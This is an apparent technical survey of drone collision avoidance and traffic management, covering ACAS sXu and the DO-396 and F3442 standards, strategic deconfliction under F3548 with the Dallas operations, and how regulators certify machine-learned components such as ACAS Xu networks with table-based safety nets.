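R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* credits Lincoln Laboratory with developing ACAS sXu alongside the FAA, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. ASTM and RTCA agreed to work jointly on its requirements, and F3442 names it as a reference architecture. DO-396 takes its risk ratios and well clear boundary from F3442 but, according to Riedel, allows small drones to fly higher.

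Like ACAS Xu, ACAS sXu uses precomputed tables and can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Turning works less well for a hovering aircraft. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues simulated a hovering rotorcraft that met aeroplanes without avoidance systems. The risk ratio was 0.028 with vertical advisories and 0.172 with horizontal ones. To move sideways, the rotorcraft had to accelerate gently to 30 knots, which takes about 25 seconds. A small drone can accelerate faster, but near the ground it has less room for the vertical manoeuvres that worked best.

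Riedel describes the main differences from ACAS Xu.

**Location of the equipment.** The sensors and computer can be on the drone, on the ground or split between the two, since a small drone may be unable to carry everything. If any of the equipment is on the ground, the designer must account for loss of the radio link. The drone must have an ADS-B receiver, and also a sensor for non-cooperative aircraft if it may meet any. ASSURE found that ground-based systems could deliver the required performance, but they cost more than onboard systems and usually needed more staff. Onboard systems struggled to perform well enough. Sagetech's *Hybrid Onboard and Ground-Based Sensor Integration of ACAS X DAA* reports on flight tests that combined onboard and ground sensors with a prototype of ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft version. Two ground radars and one onboard radar all supplied useful tracks.

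ACAS sXu has one type of alert, which serves both to keep the drone well clear and to prevent an NMAC. It does not need DO-365's early alert for agreeing a manoeuvre with controllers, because a drone with ACAS sXu might not receive separation services from them.

A low-flying drone that descends to avoid an aircraft could hit a hillside. ACAS sXu can represent terrain and obstacles as stationary aircraft, so its existing logic can account for them without a new table. The designers did not optimise the logic for avoiding terrain, so DO-396 calls this function terrain awareness rather than terrain avoidance.

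When a drone cannot avoid both a real aircraft and terrain, ACAS sXu always gives priority to avoiding the aircraft. ICAO's procedures for crewed aircraft put terrain first, because flying into the ground would kill the people on board. DO-396 assumes that a small drone hitting the ground does less harm than one hitting a crewed aircraft. This assumption is easier to accept over a field than over a crowded street, where the drone could injure people below, but the order of priority is the same in both places.

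**A smaller near-collision volume for drones.** DO-396 was the first of these standards to propose collision avoidance between small drones. It defines a near collision between them as passing within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically, a volume less than 1/600 the size of the usual NMAC cylinder. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces the usual dimensions to a 1969 FAA study group. It argues that they overstate the danger between drones with a wingspan of a metre or less, and so understate how many drones an area can hold.

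DO-396 does not require two small drones to remain well clear of each other, and its objectives for avoiding collisions between them are optional for manufacturers. The standard suggests several ways for drones to coordinate but does not specify one. The FAA has funded work on one possibility. Mosaic ATM's *Demonstration and Validation of RID DAA* describes a year-long project to build a prototype that detects other small drones from their Remote ID broadcasts.

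### The assumption that only the drone will manoeuvre

Both F3442 and DO-396 assume that the crewed aircraft's pilot will not react to the drone, so the drone must always give way. A drone no more than 25 feet across is supposedly too small for a pilot to see in time, and without a transponder or ADS-B Out, it does not appear on cockpit displays. F3442 assumes that such drones do not carry this equipment, and DO-396 prohibits it.

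This simplifies the drone's task. The drone does not need to coordinate with an aircraft that does not react, so its designers can leave out the message exchange that TCAS and ACAS Xu use. It also avoids the danger of uncoordinated manoeuvres. Riedel reports that the collision risk is higher when two aircraft with avoidance systems manoeuvre without coordinating than when only one of them has a system.

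Suppose the crop duster's pilot does see the drone, which is 50 feet higher. The drone climbs 100 feet, and the startled pilot also climbs 100 feet. The vertical gap is still 50 feet, and if they pass within 500 feet horizontally, they have an NMAC that the drone's climb alone would have prevented. Seeing the drone early could make the encounter safer, since the pilot would have time to turn well away. The danger is greatest when a pilot notices the drone only after it has begun its manoeuvre.

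Riedel warns that bright strobe lights might make a drone visible, which could make the assumption false. Yet ASSURE recommended that drones flying beyond their operators' sight have colours, lighting and designs that make them easier to see. Each measure is sensible on its own, but a drone that follows the recommendation weakens the assumption behind the standard its avoidance system was built to.

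The size limit also allows fairly large drones. A Pitts Special, a single-seat aerobatic biplane, has a wingspan of about 17 feet, and other pilots must see and avoid it under the rules. A drone with a 25-foot wingspan is about as visible, though most delivery drones are much smaller.

The assumption would also fail for a drone that broadcast its position, and the FAA's proposed rule would give such drones right of way over some crewed aircraft. The assumption never holds between two small drones, because both have avoidance systems and may manoeuvre.

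Passing F3442's tests does not show that the assumption is true, because the simulated pilot in an uncorrelated encounter model never reacts to the drone. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as trials with real pilots. The FAA sponsored flight tests of how well pilots see other aircraft, as part of a project that ran from October 2022 to October 2024. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2025) presents the data, which the FAA intends to use in standards and regulations.

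### Flight tests

ACAS sXu first flew in 2018 at Griffiss Airport in Rome, New York. Unmanned Systems Technology's *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested* (2018) reports that the system detected and avoided both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. As with ACAS Xa, such flights are too few to establish a risk ratio.

Between 2019 and 2021, ASSURE completed seven rounds of flight tests of other small-drone systems in Alaska, New Mexico and North Dakota, concentrating on detection. In the first round, ground radars and a camera system usually detected the intruder before human observers on the ground did. In 2021, the apparent motion of the ground produced noise in a radar carried on a drone, a problem that fixed radars do not have.

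The team began by imitating real jobs such as pipeline inspection. It then switched to systematically varying the angle, speed and height of the encounters, because results from a pipeline flight would be of little use for judging a delivery flight. ASTM's committee on test methods has used the team's findings. When ASTM published the 2023 edition of F3442, that committee was still drafting the test methods, so manufacturers had no agreed way to check whether they met the standard's requirements.

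### Four drones in the same airspace

F3442 and DO-396 specify how a drone gets out of the way but not how it returns to its route. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023), by Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues at Boeing, tested whole flights. The team simulated four aircraft crossing an area about 20 kilometres wide, all at 500 feet, with 122,416 combinations of starting points and destinations. In each run, all four aircraft used the same avoidance logic, either ACAS sXu or DAIDALUS, NASA's rule-based program. A run timed out if any aircraft had not arrived after 1,000 seconds.

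In some runs the team gave the aircraft an order of priority, so that each ignored alerts about those ranked below it. In these results the aircraft could avoid each other only by turning:

| Logic and its horizontal boundary | Priorities | Extra fuel | Runs with aircraft within 2,000 feet | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS sXu, 2,000 feet | No | 20.7% | 4.1% | 0.16% |
| ACAS sXu, 2,000 feet | Yes | 10.9% | 20% | 0.002% |
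| DAIDALUS, 4,000 feet | No | 9.7% | 0.007% | 1.6% |
| DAIDALUS, 4,000 feet | Yes | 4.8% | 0.004% | 0% |
| DAIDALUS, 2,000 feet | Yes | 1.3% | 11% | 0% |

Without any avoidance system, aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other in 78.5% of runs. Dividing the rate with ACAS sXu by that figure gives a loss-of-well-clear ratio of 0.052 without priorities and 0.253 with them. Both are well below F3442's limit of 0.40, but the system used about a fifth more fuel without priorities, and about one run in 600 timed out. F3442 doesn't limit fuel use or timeouts. The timeouts are a form of the livelock that Stroeve and colleagues found with ACAS Xu.

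The ratios do not show that ACAS sXu complies with F3442. The standard requires encounters that represent real traffic, in which a crewed aircraft does not react. Here, four aircraft all avoided one another. Also, the 2,000-foot boundary is meant for crewed aircraft and large drones, and DO-396 has a much smaller volume for encounters between small drones.

The study also doesn't settle which logic is better. DAIDALUS's usual boundary was set to keep twice the distance that ACAS sXu's did. When both used 2,000 feet and priorities, DAIDALUS had fewer close passes and used less fuel. Without priorities, ACAS sXu had fewer close passes than that version of DAIDALUS but used far more fuel. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the added priorities conflict with rules that ACAS sXu already has for handling several aircraft. They had also not yet connected its vertical advisories to their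 simulation. Allowing climbs cut DAIDALUS's rate of passes within 4,000 feet from 2.4% to 0.0009%, so vertical advisories would probably improve ACAS sXu's results as well.

Full simulations took a lot of computing, so the team repeated the runs but stopped each one when the first aircraft was clear of conflict, to see whether shorter runs could predict the full results. The number and size of the turns up to that point predicted the extra fuel well. These turns came before any return to course, which suggests that much of the extra fuel use came from the avoidance logic rather than the team's own software for resuming the route. The same measures explained only 11% of the variation in close passes within 2,000 feet. Testing the avoidance manoeuvre alone could therefore show that a system wastes fuel, but not how well it keeps several drones apart over a whole flight.

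ACAS sXu also responded slightly differently when the team rotated the same traffic pattern to face another direction, although orientation should not affect the best manoeuvre. Engineers therefore cannot test one orientation and assume that the others will match. Testing them all takes a lot of computing time. Each run with ACAS sXu took about 78 seconds on one processor core, and the full set amounts to about 110 days, compared with about two hours for DAIDALUS. The neural network versions of the ACAS X tables would be faster, but the team found none that could handle more than one intruder.

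### Use in Europe

RTCA expects regulators to use DO-396 as a basis for Technical Standard Orders, but the standard's design reflects American airspace. EUROCAE, the European standards body, invited comments on a draft report, ER-032, on whether ACAS sXu would work under European constraints (EUROCAE, 2024). The same group was drafting a European equipment standard for DAA at very low level. EUROCAE's *New Publication* announced the finished report, which assesses whether ACAS sXu is feasible in the European Union and compatible with U-space. U-space consists of airspace that European countries can designate for drones, together with the digital services that support them.

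In U-space, crewed aircraft can make themselves detectable with ADS-L, a simpler broadcast format, instead of certified ADS-B Out. EASA (2025) foresees no rule making ADS-L compulsory. But DO-396 requires a drone to have a receiver only for ADS-B, so an aircraft using ADS-L could meet the European rule and still be undetectable to that receiver. To detect it, the drone would need a second receiver, a position report from a U-space service, or a sensor that detects non-cooperative aircraft.

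Riedel found no DAA standard for U-space in April 2025. EUROCAE had published a description of very low-level flight that lists other aircraft, obstacles, weather, wildlife and people on the ground as hazards, but no committee had yet turned it into requirements for a DAA system.

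## 2021 to 2026: traffic management between drones

Uncrewed aircraft traffic management (UTM) aims to keep drones from getting close to each other by having their operators share plans before takeoff, whereas DAA systems respond to aircraft that are already close. NASA, the FAA and industry began developing UTM in 2015 and tried it out in a series of field tests, according to *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2024). GAO describes an arrangement in which the FAA sets the rules and operators coordinate their flights through outside companies called service suppliers. Air traffic controllers do not direct the drones.

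NASA published early requirements for UAS service suppliers, and these requirements became the basis for ASTM F3548, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021).

### Sharing a plan before takeoff

Under F3548, an operator describes each flight as an *operational intent*, a set of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. A drone inspecting a building site might need one block for the whole flight, while a delivery drone usually has a chain of overlapping blocks along its route. The blocks include margins for navigation errors, wind and late departures, so other suppliers do not need to know how accurately the drone flies.

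The operator's supplier then takes the plan through these steps:

1. **Discovery.** The supplier asks a shared *discovery service* which other suppliers have flights nearby. This service stores only each flight's approximate location and its supplier's contact details. Its map is coarse, so it sometimes lists flights that are merely close, but it does not miss a real overlap.
2. **Exchange.** The supplier gets the full intents directly from the other suppliers. Version numbers let it confirm that they are current.
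3. **Conflict check.** Two intents conflict if a block from one shares at least one point in space with a block from the other and their times overlap.
4. **Priority.** An operator must plan around any flight with higher priority. For flights of equal priority, the regulator decides whether conflicts are allowed. If they are not, the flight planned first keeps its blocks.
5. **Acceptance.** An intent with no forbidden conflicts becomes "accepted", and then "activated" when the operator is ready to fly.
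6. **Conformance monitoring.** During the flight, the supplier can compare the drone's reported positions with its blocks. If the drone strays or stops reporting for too long, the intent becomes "nonconforming". The supplier adds blocks covering where the drone may go and alerts the suppliers of nearby flights. If the drone does not recover in time, the intent becomes "contingent", and the only step left is to end it.

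The standard requires suppliers to detect conflicts but deliberately does not specify how to resolve them. Its main numerical requirement is that operators draw their blocks so the drone stays inside them for "at least 95 percent of total flight time". Suppliers track this over many flights. An operator who keeps falling short may have drawn the blocks badly or overestimated the drone's performance.

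### Two flights through one block

Suppose drone A has an accepted plan that reserves a block of airspace over a road junction, between 150 and 250 feet up, from 10:04:00 to 10:06:00. The operator of drone B then asks to reserve a block over the same junction between 200 and 300 feet, from 10:05:30 to 10:07:00. The two blocks overlap between 200 and 250 feet for 30 seconds, so they conflict. The drones' expected crossing times might be more than a minute apart, but the check compares only the blocks.

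If both flights have the same priority and the regulator forbids conflicts, B's operator has to change its plan. It could fly above 250 feet, go around the junction or wait. The operator chooses to wait one minute, which moves B's block to 10:06:30–10:08:00, and the supplier accepts the new plan.

A then meets a headwind and is still in the junction block when its reservation ends at 10:06:00. Its supplier marks A as nonconforming and reserves the block until 10:07:00, which overlaps B's new time. B's supplier receives a notification and can ask for A's position. Under F3548, B's operator then decides what to do, and might have B hover short of the junction.

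A leaves the block at 10:06:40 and enters the next one on its route, which is still valid. It has spent 40 seconds of a 15-minute flight outside its reservation, so it is in conformance for 95.6% of the flight. A therefore meets the 95% requirement even on this flight alone, although it spent ten seconds in B's reserved airspace.

### What the 95% leaves open

The requirement does not limit how far a drone may stray during the other 5% of the time. F3548 also lets two intents sit side by side with no gap between them. Xue and colleagues calculated what this could mean for collisions, assuming that drones' positions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. They counted a collision when two drones came within a cylinder 10 feet in radius and 10 feet high. Each pair of flights in their examples shared the same minute and added up to one flight hour:

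| Layout of the two intents | Gap between them | Collisions per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| At an angle | None | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| At an angle | 500 feet | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Parallel | None | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Parallel | 100 feet | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

All four pairs satisfy the rule against overlaps, but the highest risk is about 3,700 times the lowest. Xue and colleagues propose that the standard also require operators to show that their drones' positions follow a stated distribution, and suppliers to leave enough space or time between intents to meet a target level of safety.

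The calculation depends on the bell curve, so the real risk is higher if a failing drone tends to wander much farther than the curve predicts. Operators can check the curve against flight data, but representative data will not exist until regulators allow dense traffic, and regulators want to know the risk before they allow it.

### A promise and a response

A DAA standard constrains how a drone responds to a surprise, and engineers need millions of simulated encounters to judge whether the response is good enough. F3548 instead sets rules for a promise the operator makes before the flight and for checking whether the operator kept it. Software can calculate exactly whether two sets of blocks overlap, without an encounter model or assumptions about a pilot's reactions. A log of positions shows how much of the flight the drone spent inside its blocks.

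These checks are easier because the specification covers less. Separate blocks keep two drones apart only while each stays inside its own. *SkyTrakx* (2020), a toolkit for simulating and verifying UTM protocols, states this assumption explicitly and separately analyzes whether a drone can stay in its declared blocks.

A drone may also have to leave its reserved blocks to avoid a collision, for example when it turns away from a crop duster as a DAA standard requires. According to ASTM, its intent may then have to become contingent if the supplier cannot find a new conflict-free plan that includes the manoeuvre.

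ASTM estimates that planning flights in this way, known as *strategic deconfliction*, makes mid-air collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many drones take part and how often they depart from their plans. Suppose planning removes 99.9% of the risk between two participating drones, but one in ten of the drones that a participant might meet does not take part. The participant's remaining risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 10% of the original, which is a 10-fold improvement instead of a 1,000-fold one.

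### North Texas

The largest test of strategic deconfliction in the United States began around Dallas. CANSO's *Scaling up drone operations*, an article from the trade body for air traffic control providers, says the FAA had asked operators to propose ways to reduce the risk of collisions between drones. Several companies that flew or planned to fly in Dallas set up shared committees and principles, without relying on government data services. The FAA then issued a letter accepting their strategic deconfliction service. The group grew from four service providers to about 15 companies, with around 5,000 flights a day.

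Before accepting a supplier, the FAA looks for evidence that the supplier's software follows the protocol. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires suppliers of conflict detection and conformance monitoring to submit a report from an accepted set of automated tests. One report published by InterUSS, an open-source project that writes such tests, includes a check that the discovery service rejects a new intent created directly in the nonconforming state. Passing these tests shows that suppliers can exchange plans correctly, but not how well real drones follow them.

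Flight results have come mainly from the companies themselves. The delivery companies Flytrex and Wing began coordinating automatically in May 2025. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) reports that they made about 8,000 flights in overlapping airspace in the suburbs of Little Elm and Wylie in January and February 2026. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. In Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026) reports that Flytrex's overlapping flights with other operators had reached nearly 10,000 a month by June.

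Flytrex reported no airspace conflicts. In F3548, a conflict is an overlap between two plans, so if Flytrex used the word in that sense, the result shows that the software kept the plans from overlapping. It does not show how often drones left their blocks or how close they came to each other. The 8,000 flights are also too few to establish a low enough collision rate. Operators would need about 860,000 flight hours without a collision to rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate as high as the worst in Xue and colleagues' table.

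The trial provides more evidence that competing companies can run the system every day than it does about how to prioritise flights. HSToday's *The Airspace Challenge Facing America's Public Safety Drone Programs* says there has been only limited testing of how to prioritise police and other emergency drones over deliveries. F3548 allows for priority levels but leaves regulators to assign them. It also does not require fair access, so a company that plans early could take the best routes. Suppliers only have to log data that could inform a later rule. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management* lists priority, negotiation and fairness among the subjects for the next edition.

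### Certifying the suppliers

The FAA (2025) has proposed rules for UTM suppliers as part of its larger rule on BVLOS flight. A new Part 146 of the federal aviation regulations would let the agency certify and directly oversee companies that provide data services to drone operators. CANSO says the proposal would also require strategic deconfliction over populated areas. That would raise participation, one of the two factors that most affect ASTM's safety estimate.

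The European Union's U-space regulations, adopted in 2021, generally require drone operators in designated airspace to use a certified service provider. The provider authorises flights, shares traffic information, identifies drones over a network and warns operators about airspace restrictions. Crewed aircraft in U-space that are not receiving an air traffic control service must make their positions electronically detectable, which F3548 does not require.

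Europe has been slower to put its system into use. According to CANSO, EASA issued its first certificate to a U-space service provider in 2025, and Europe still had no designated U-space airspace in 2026. CANSO contrasts Europe's top-down approach with the American one, in which operators started flying under existing standards while regulators worked on permanent rules. Its account relies heavily on Reinaldo Negron, head of UTM at Wing, which has an interest in the American approach. The two systems may still share technology, since European guidance lists F3548 as a possible way to comply with the U-space regulations.

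### Planning ahead or adjusting in flight

As traffic grows, companies disagree about whether planning before takeoff is enough. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and Robinson Helicopter differ over strategic deconfliction, which is done before takeoff, and "dynamic" deconfliction, in which drones change course in flight as nearby traffic changes.

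Negron told CANSO that "existing drones and UTM services are ready for the envisioned commercial scale". He cited 100,000 overlapping drone flights a month in the United States and argued that operators can start with existing standards and refine the rules over time. His figure equals the monthly average of all flights CANSO says UTM supported in the first five months of 2026, so it probably includes many that never came near another company's drone.

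Robinson, which makes light helicopters, appears to favour the dynamic approach. Helicopters often fly low, and F3548 does not keep drones away from them unless someone has marked off airspace for the flight.

Other supporters of in-flight deconfliction point to traffic density. SkyPuzzler, which is developing what it calls a "digital air traffic controller", says drones will need in-flight deconfliction as traffic grows beyond today's fairly low levels, according to Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale*. SkyPuzzler would profit from that need, but arithmetic supports its claim. Suppose drones fly at 50 feet per second through a block 3,000 feet long. Each takes 60 seconds to cross, and a 30-second margin at either end extends the reservation to 120 seconds, so the block can take only 30 flights an hour. Drones that could safely stay 500 feet apart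 by adjusting their speed in flight could follow each other every 10 seconds, or 360 an hour. Shortening the block to 500 feet would raise the planned capacity only to about 51 flights an hour, because the time margins would stay the same.

Unexpected changes are a problem even in light traffic. Commercial UAV News describes a second layer of coordination for changes during a flight, such as when drones respond to emergencies. F3548 leaves such cases to the operators. In the junction example, B's operator learned that A was late, but no standard specified which drone should move or how.

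The technology for coordinating avoidance between drones is also incomplete. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) says that current UTM concepts do not define the radio channel between drones, the format of their messages, how recent the information must be, or how a drone can verify who sent it. DO-396 includes a small near-collision volume for drones, but it does not specify coordination either. In-flight avoidance also carries risks, including the livelock that appeared in simulations of ACAS Xu.

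The Dallas results support Wing's position at present traffic levels, but they are weak evidence about much denser traffic. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025) argues that researchers need large simulations to test how UTM would cope under heavy load. Planning can make conflicts in flight rarer, but even if it scales well, drones will sometimes leave their blocks, so some way of resolving those conflicts will still be necessary.

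### Crewed aircraft that take no part

CANSO says that staying below 400 feet keeps US drones separate from civil aviation, but people in the industry told GAO that helicopters, small planes, gliders and crop dusters often fly in the same airspace as drones.

F3548 lets an authorised organisation publish a *constraint*, a block of airspace with a start and end time, so that drones can plan around a crewed flight. If the crop duster's pilot reported a morning's spraying and the organisation published a constraint for it, the delivery drone's supplier would see the constraint and tell the operator. The supplier has no further duty, and the operator is responsible for following any restriction.

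If nobody reports the spraying, the discovery service has nothing to return, so the drone's plan passes the conflict check. The drone can stay inside its blocks for the entire flight and still hit the crop duster. ASTM states that F3548 does not cover conflicts with crewed aircraft outside a constraint, or with drones that do not take part in UTM. The delivery drone still needs a DAA system that can detect an aircraft that has shared neither its plan nor its position.

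## 2021 to 2026: certifying components learned from data

A small drone may have to rely on a camera to find aircraft that share neither their flight plans nor their positions, and modern software for spotting distant aircraft in images is usually built with machine learning. Engineers adjust the numbers inside a neural network, called its *weights*, until its outputs match a set of examples, rather than writing the software rule by rule. Aviation's software standards assume that someone has written down what each part of a program should do, so regulators have had to work out what evidence to ask for instead.

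### Tracing requirements to code

Developers normally certify airborne software under DO-178C, an RTCA standard that EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. Its requirements get stricter with the harm a fault could do, from Level E, for faults with no effect on safety, to Level A, for faults that could destroy the aircraft. At the stricter levels, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it.

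TCAS, for example, has a rule against issuing resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, so a line somewhere in the code compares the aircraft's height with 1,000. Tests at 990 and 1,010 feet check both outcomes. Engineers can also trace code back to requirements. If no test runs a line, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there.

Suppose engineers train a network to follow the same rule, using examples of heights and correct responses. The number 1,000 appears nowhere in the network's weights. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, and nearly all of its code runs for every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the network behaves.

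The training examples also now define part of the requirement. If they include heights up to 900 feet and from 1,100 feet up, but none in between, training could put the limit anywhere in that gap and the network would still match every example. A reviewer would have to look for this mistake in the data, because the code contains no error.

### Learning assurance

EASA proposed moving the checks to the data and the training process, according to Aviation Today (2021). It calls this *learning assurance*, defined as planned work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The component must also meet its requirements and perform well on inputs that were not in its training data.

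The work starts from an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the component must work. For a drone's camera, this might be daylight, visibility of at least 5 kilometres, and aircraft with wingspans of 8 to 20 metres, seen against sky or ground. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* (2026) shows how developers can derive such a domain for collision avoidance from a description of the operation and a breakdown of the system's functions.

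The developers must show that their images cover the domain, that the labels are correct, and that the images used for the final test were not used in training. If the domain includes snow-covered fields and the dataset has none, a reviewer can find the gap without running the network.

EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs. Suppose a detector finds the aircraft in all of 3,000 test images. If the images are independent and typical of real flights, the true miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. But consecutive frames from one flight are nearly identical, so 3,000 of them support a much weaker claim. Finally, developers must show that the network performs as well on the aircraft's smaller computer as it did on the computers used to train it.

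### Rules still in draft

The FAA has taken a different approach. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance as a strategy of learning from individual projects, starting with those where errors do little harm. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed after approval, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. The FAA's first approvals will cover only learned systems.

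In one early project, Collins Aerospace developed a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It used a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed a lot of computing. The function was at Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. Cofer works for Collins, so this account comes partly from the applicant.

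SAE International, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineering, and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that both regulators could accept. They formed their committee in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft in late October, with a target of 31 December 2026.

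| Document | Scope | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | AI that assists people or works with them | Published guidance |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 (June 2026) | Adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning | Comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | General requirements for AI that assists people or works with them | Comments closed in March; EASA had not yet responded in September |
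| FAA roadmap (2024) | Principles for approving AI case by case | Strategy without detailed rules |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Development process for machine learning in aircraft and ground systems | Draft |

The EASA dates come from a conference paper by EASA (2026), EASA's (2026) notice inviting comments on the June concept paper, and Ryan (2026). In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan reported that a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. A drone that turns away from traffic without human supervision would probably count as advanced automation, which the first proposal does not cover.

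The regulators disagree about what deserves most attention. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. A careful process can still produce a network that fails, which supports the FAA's concern. But measurements of the finished network depend on the test data, so a reviewer has to know how the developers chose that data.

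The first edition of ARP6983/ED-324 will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. EASA will not initially accept learned components at those two levels either. The most critical ACAS Xa software must meet Level B, so a neural network could not yet replace it by this route. The ACAS Xa order does not cover small drones, and the FAA's roadmap treats uncrewed aircraft as a good place to gain early experience.

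### A network with part of the table as backup

French researchers used ACAS Xu to test whether they could make a convincing case for a network in a safety-critical role. Earlier proofs with Reluplex had covered selected properties of the ACAS Xu networks, but not agreement with the whole table. The French design keeps the network and adds a *safety net*, made up of those parts of the table that the network might get wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe the method:

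1. Engineers divide the possible inputs into boxes, using the values stored in the table as boundaries.
2. For each box, a verification program works out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it, and compares them with the table's.
3. If the program cannot confirm that they agree, the engineers store that box's table entries in the safety net.
4. In flight, the system first checks whether the current situation falls in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table entry, and otherwise it runs the network.

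Suppose the table advises a weak left turn throughout a box. If the program proves that the network can only advise a weak left there, the system uses the network in that box. If the network could advise a strong left at even one point, the system uses the table. The researchers first ran a fast program called DeepPoly, then tried slower solvers, including Reluplex, on the boxes it left undecided. The system also uses the table in any box that no program can settle, which takes some memory but does not make the system less safe.

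Two network designs were tested on a slice of the table with 304,000 boxes, in which both aircraft flew at fixed speeds and had already lost vertical separation. The networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%. Their weights took up about 122 and 218 megabytes, and the safety nets added 162 and 39 kilobytes. Covering other speeds and times would require larger safety nets.

A network that matches the table in 95% of states on average can still do poorly in the states that matter most, those that require a manoeuvre. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that networks matched the table in only about 57% to 70% of these states. If 90% of states need no manoeuvre, a network that matches the table in 99% of those and 60% of the rest still averages 95%. The weakness depends partly on training, since the method Julian and colleagues used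 kept 90% to 94% of the table's turn advisories. With a safety net, the advisories match the table however well the network is trained, but the quality of the training still affects how much of the table the aircraft must carry.

Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) set out the argument for approval in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*. They treat the table as the specification. Proving that the learned component agrees with the table in every box, and using the table itself where the proof fails, then amounts to testing every requirement. This restores the tracing that DO-178C expects, because each advisory corresponds to a table entry, but any mistake in the table remains. They also warned that they might have to revise parts of the argument to fit the final ARP6983/ED-324, which is still unpublished.

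Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical logic. Their best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units and reproduced at least 97% of the table. Together with the stored corrections, these networks made the horizontal system almost a thousand times smaller and the vertical system more than ten times smaller. The team compared outputs at every point in the table, which is simpler than proving agreement throughout each box but gives no guarantee between points. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones the team compressed.

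### What "detect every aircraft" leaves open

The ACAS Xu logic receives a handful of numbers, and its table holds a correct answer for each stored combination. By contrast, a single image from the cameras in ViSafe, an avoidance system from Carnegie Mellon University, has about 1.25 million pixels. Nobody can list which combinations of pixels show an aircraft, so developers can only give examples that people have labelled.

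At long range, even the labels are hard to produce. In *Detection and Tracking of Aircraft in the Far-Field*, Dolph, Minwalla and colleagues studied video that NASA recorded from a small drone in 2018. At 3.4 kilometres, a Cirrus SR22 light aeroplane was three pixels wide and one pixel high. The team located it by starting with a close view and stepping backwards through the images until the aeroplane disappeared.

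A requirement to detect every aircraft must also specify the sizes of aircraft, the weather, the backgrounds, the range, the probability of detection and the acceptable number of false alarms. Without a limit on false alarms, a detector could pass by reporting an aircraft everywhere. Designers of ACAS X faced a similar tradeoff between collisions and alerts, but they could calculate its effects from a model of how aircraft move. Katz and colleagues note that cameras and similar sensors are difficult to model, although developers still need to measure their abilities and derive requirements for them.

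The probability of detection also needs careful wording, because two detectors can both find the aircraft in 90% of frames and carry very different risks. If a detector's misses are independent, the chance of missing the aircraft ten times in a row is 1 in 10 billion. If the detector instead misses every frame of the one aircraft in ten that flies in front of a wooded hill, the chance is 1 in 10.

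Aircraft on a collision course are even harder to detect. An aircraft approaching head-on barely moves across the image, so software that looks for movement has little to detect.

### From manoeuvre to detection range

The required range follows from what the drone must do after detecting the aircraft:

range = closing speed × (time to detect + time to choose a manoeuvre + time to get clear)

Dolph and colleagues estimated the timing for a drone flying at 10 metres per second that had to stay 300 metres (about 1,000 feet) to one side of the intruder. Turning right and flying that far takes about 30 seconds. They allowed 6 seconds to detect the intruder and another 6 to choose the manoeuvre.

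| | Small fixed-wing drone | Cirrus SR22 |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on closing speed | 28 m/s | 63 m/s |
| Range at which the turn must begin | 840 m | 1,890 m |
| Range needed, including 12 seconds of processing | 1,176 m | 2,646 m |
| Range at which a person could find it in the images | 1,006–1,168 m | 2,401–3,406 m |

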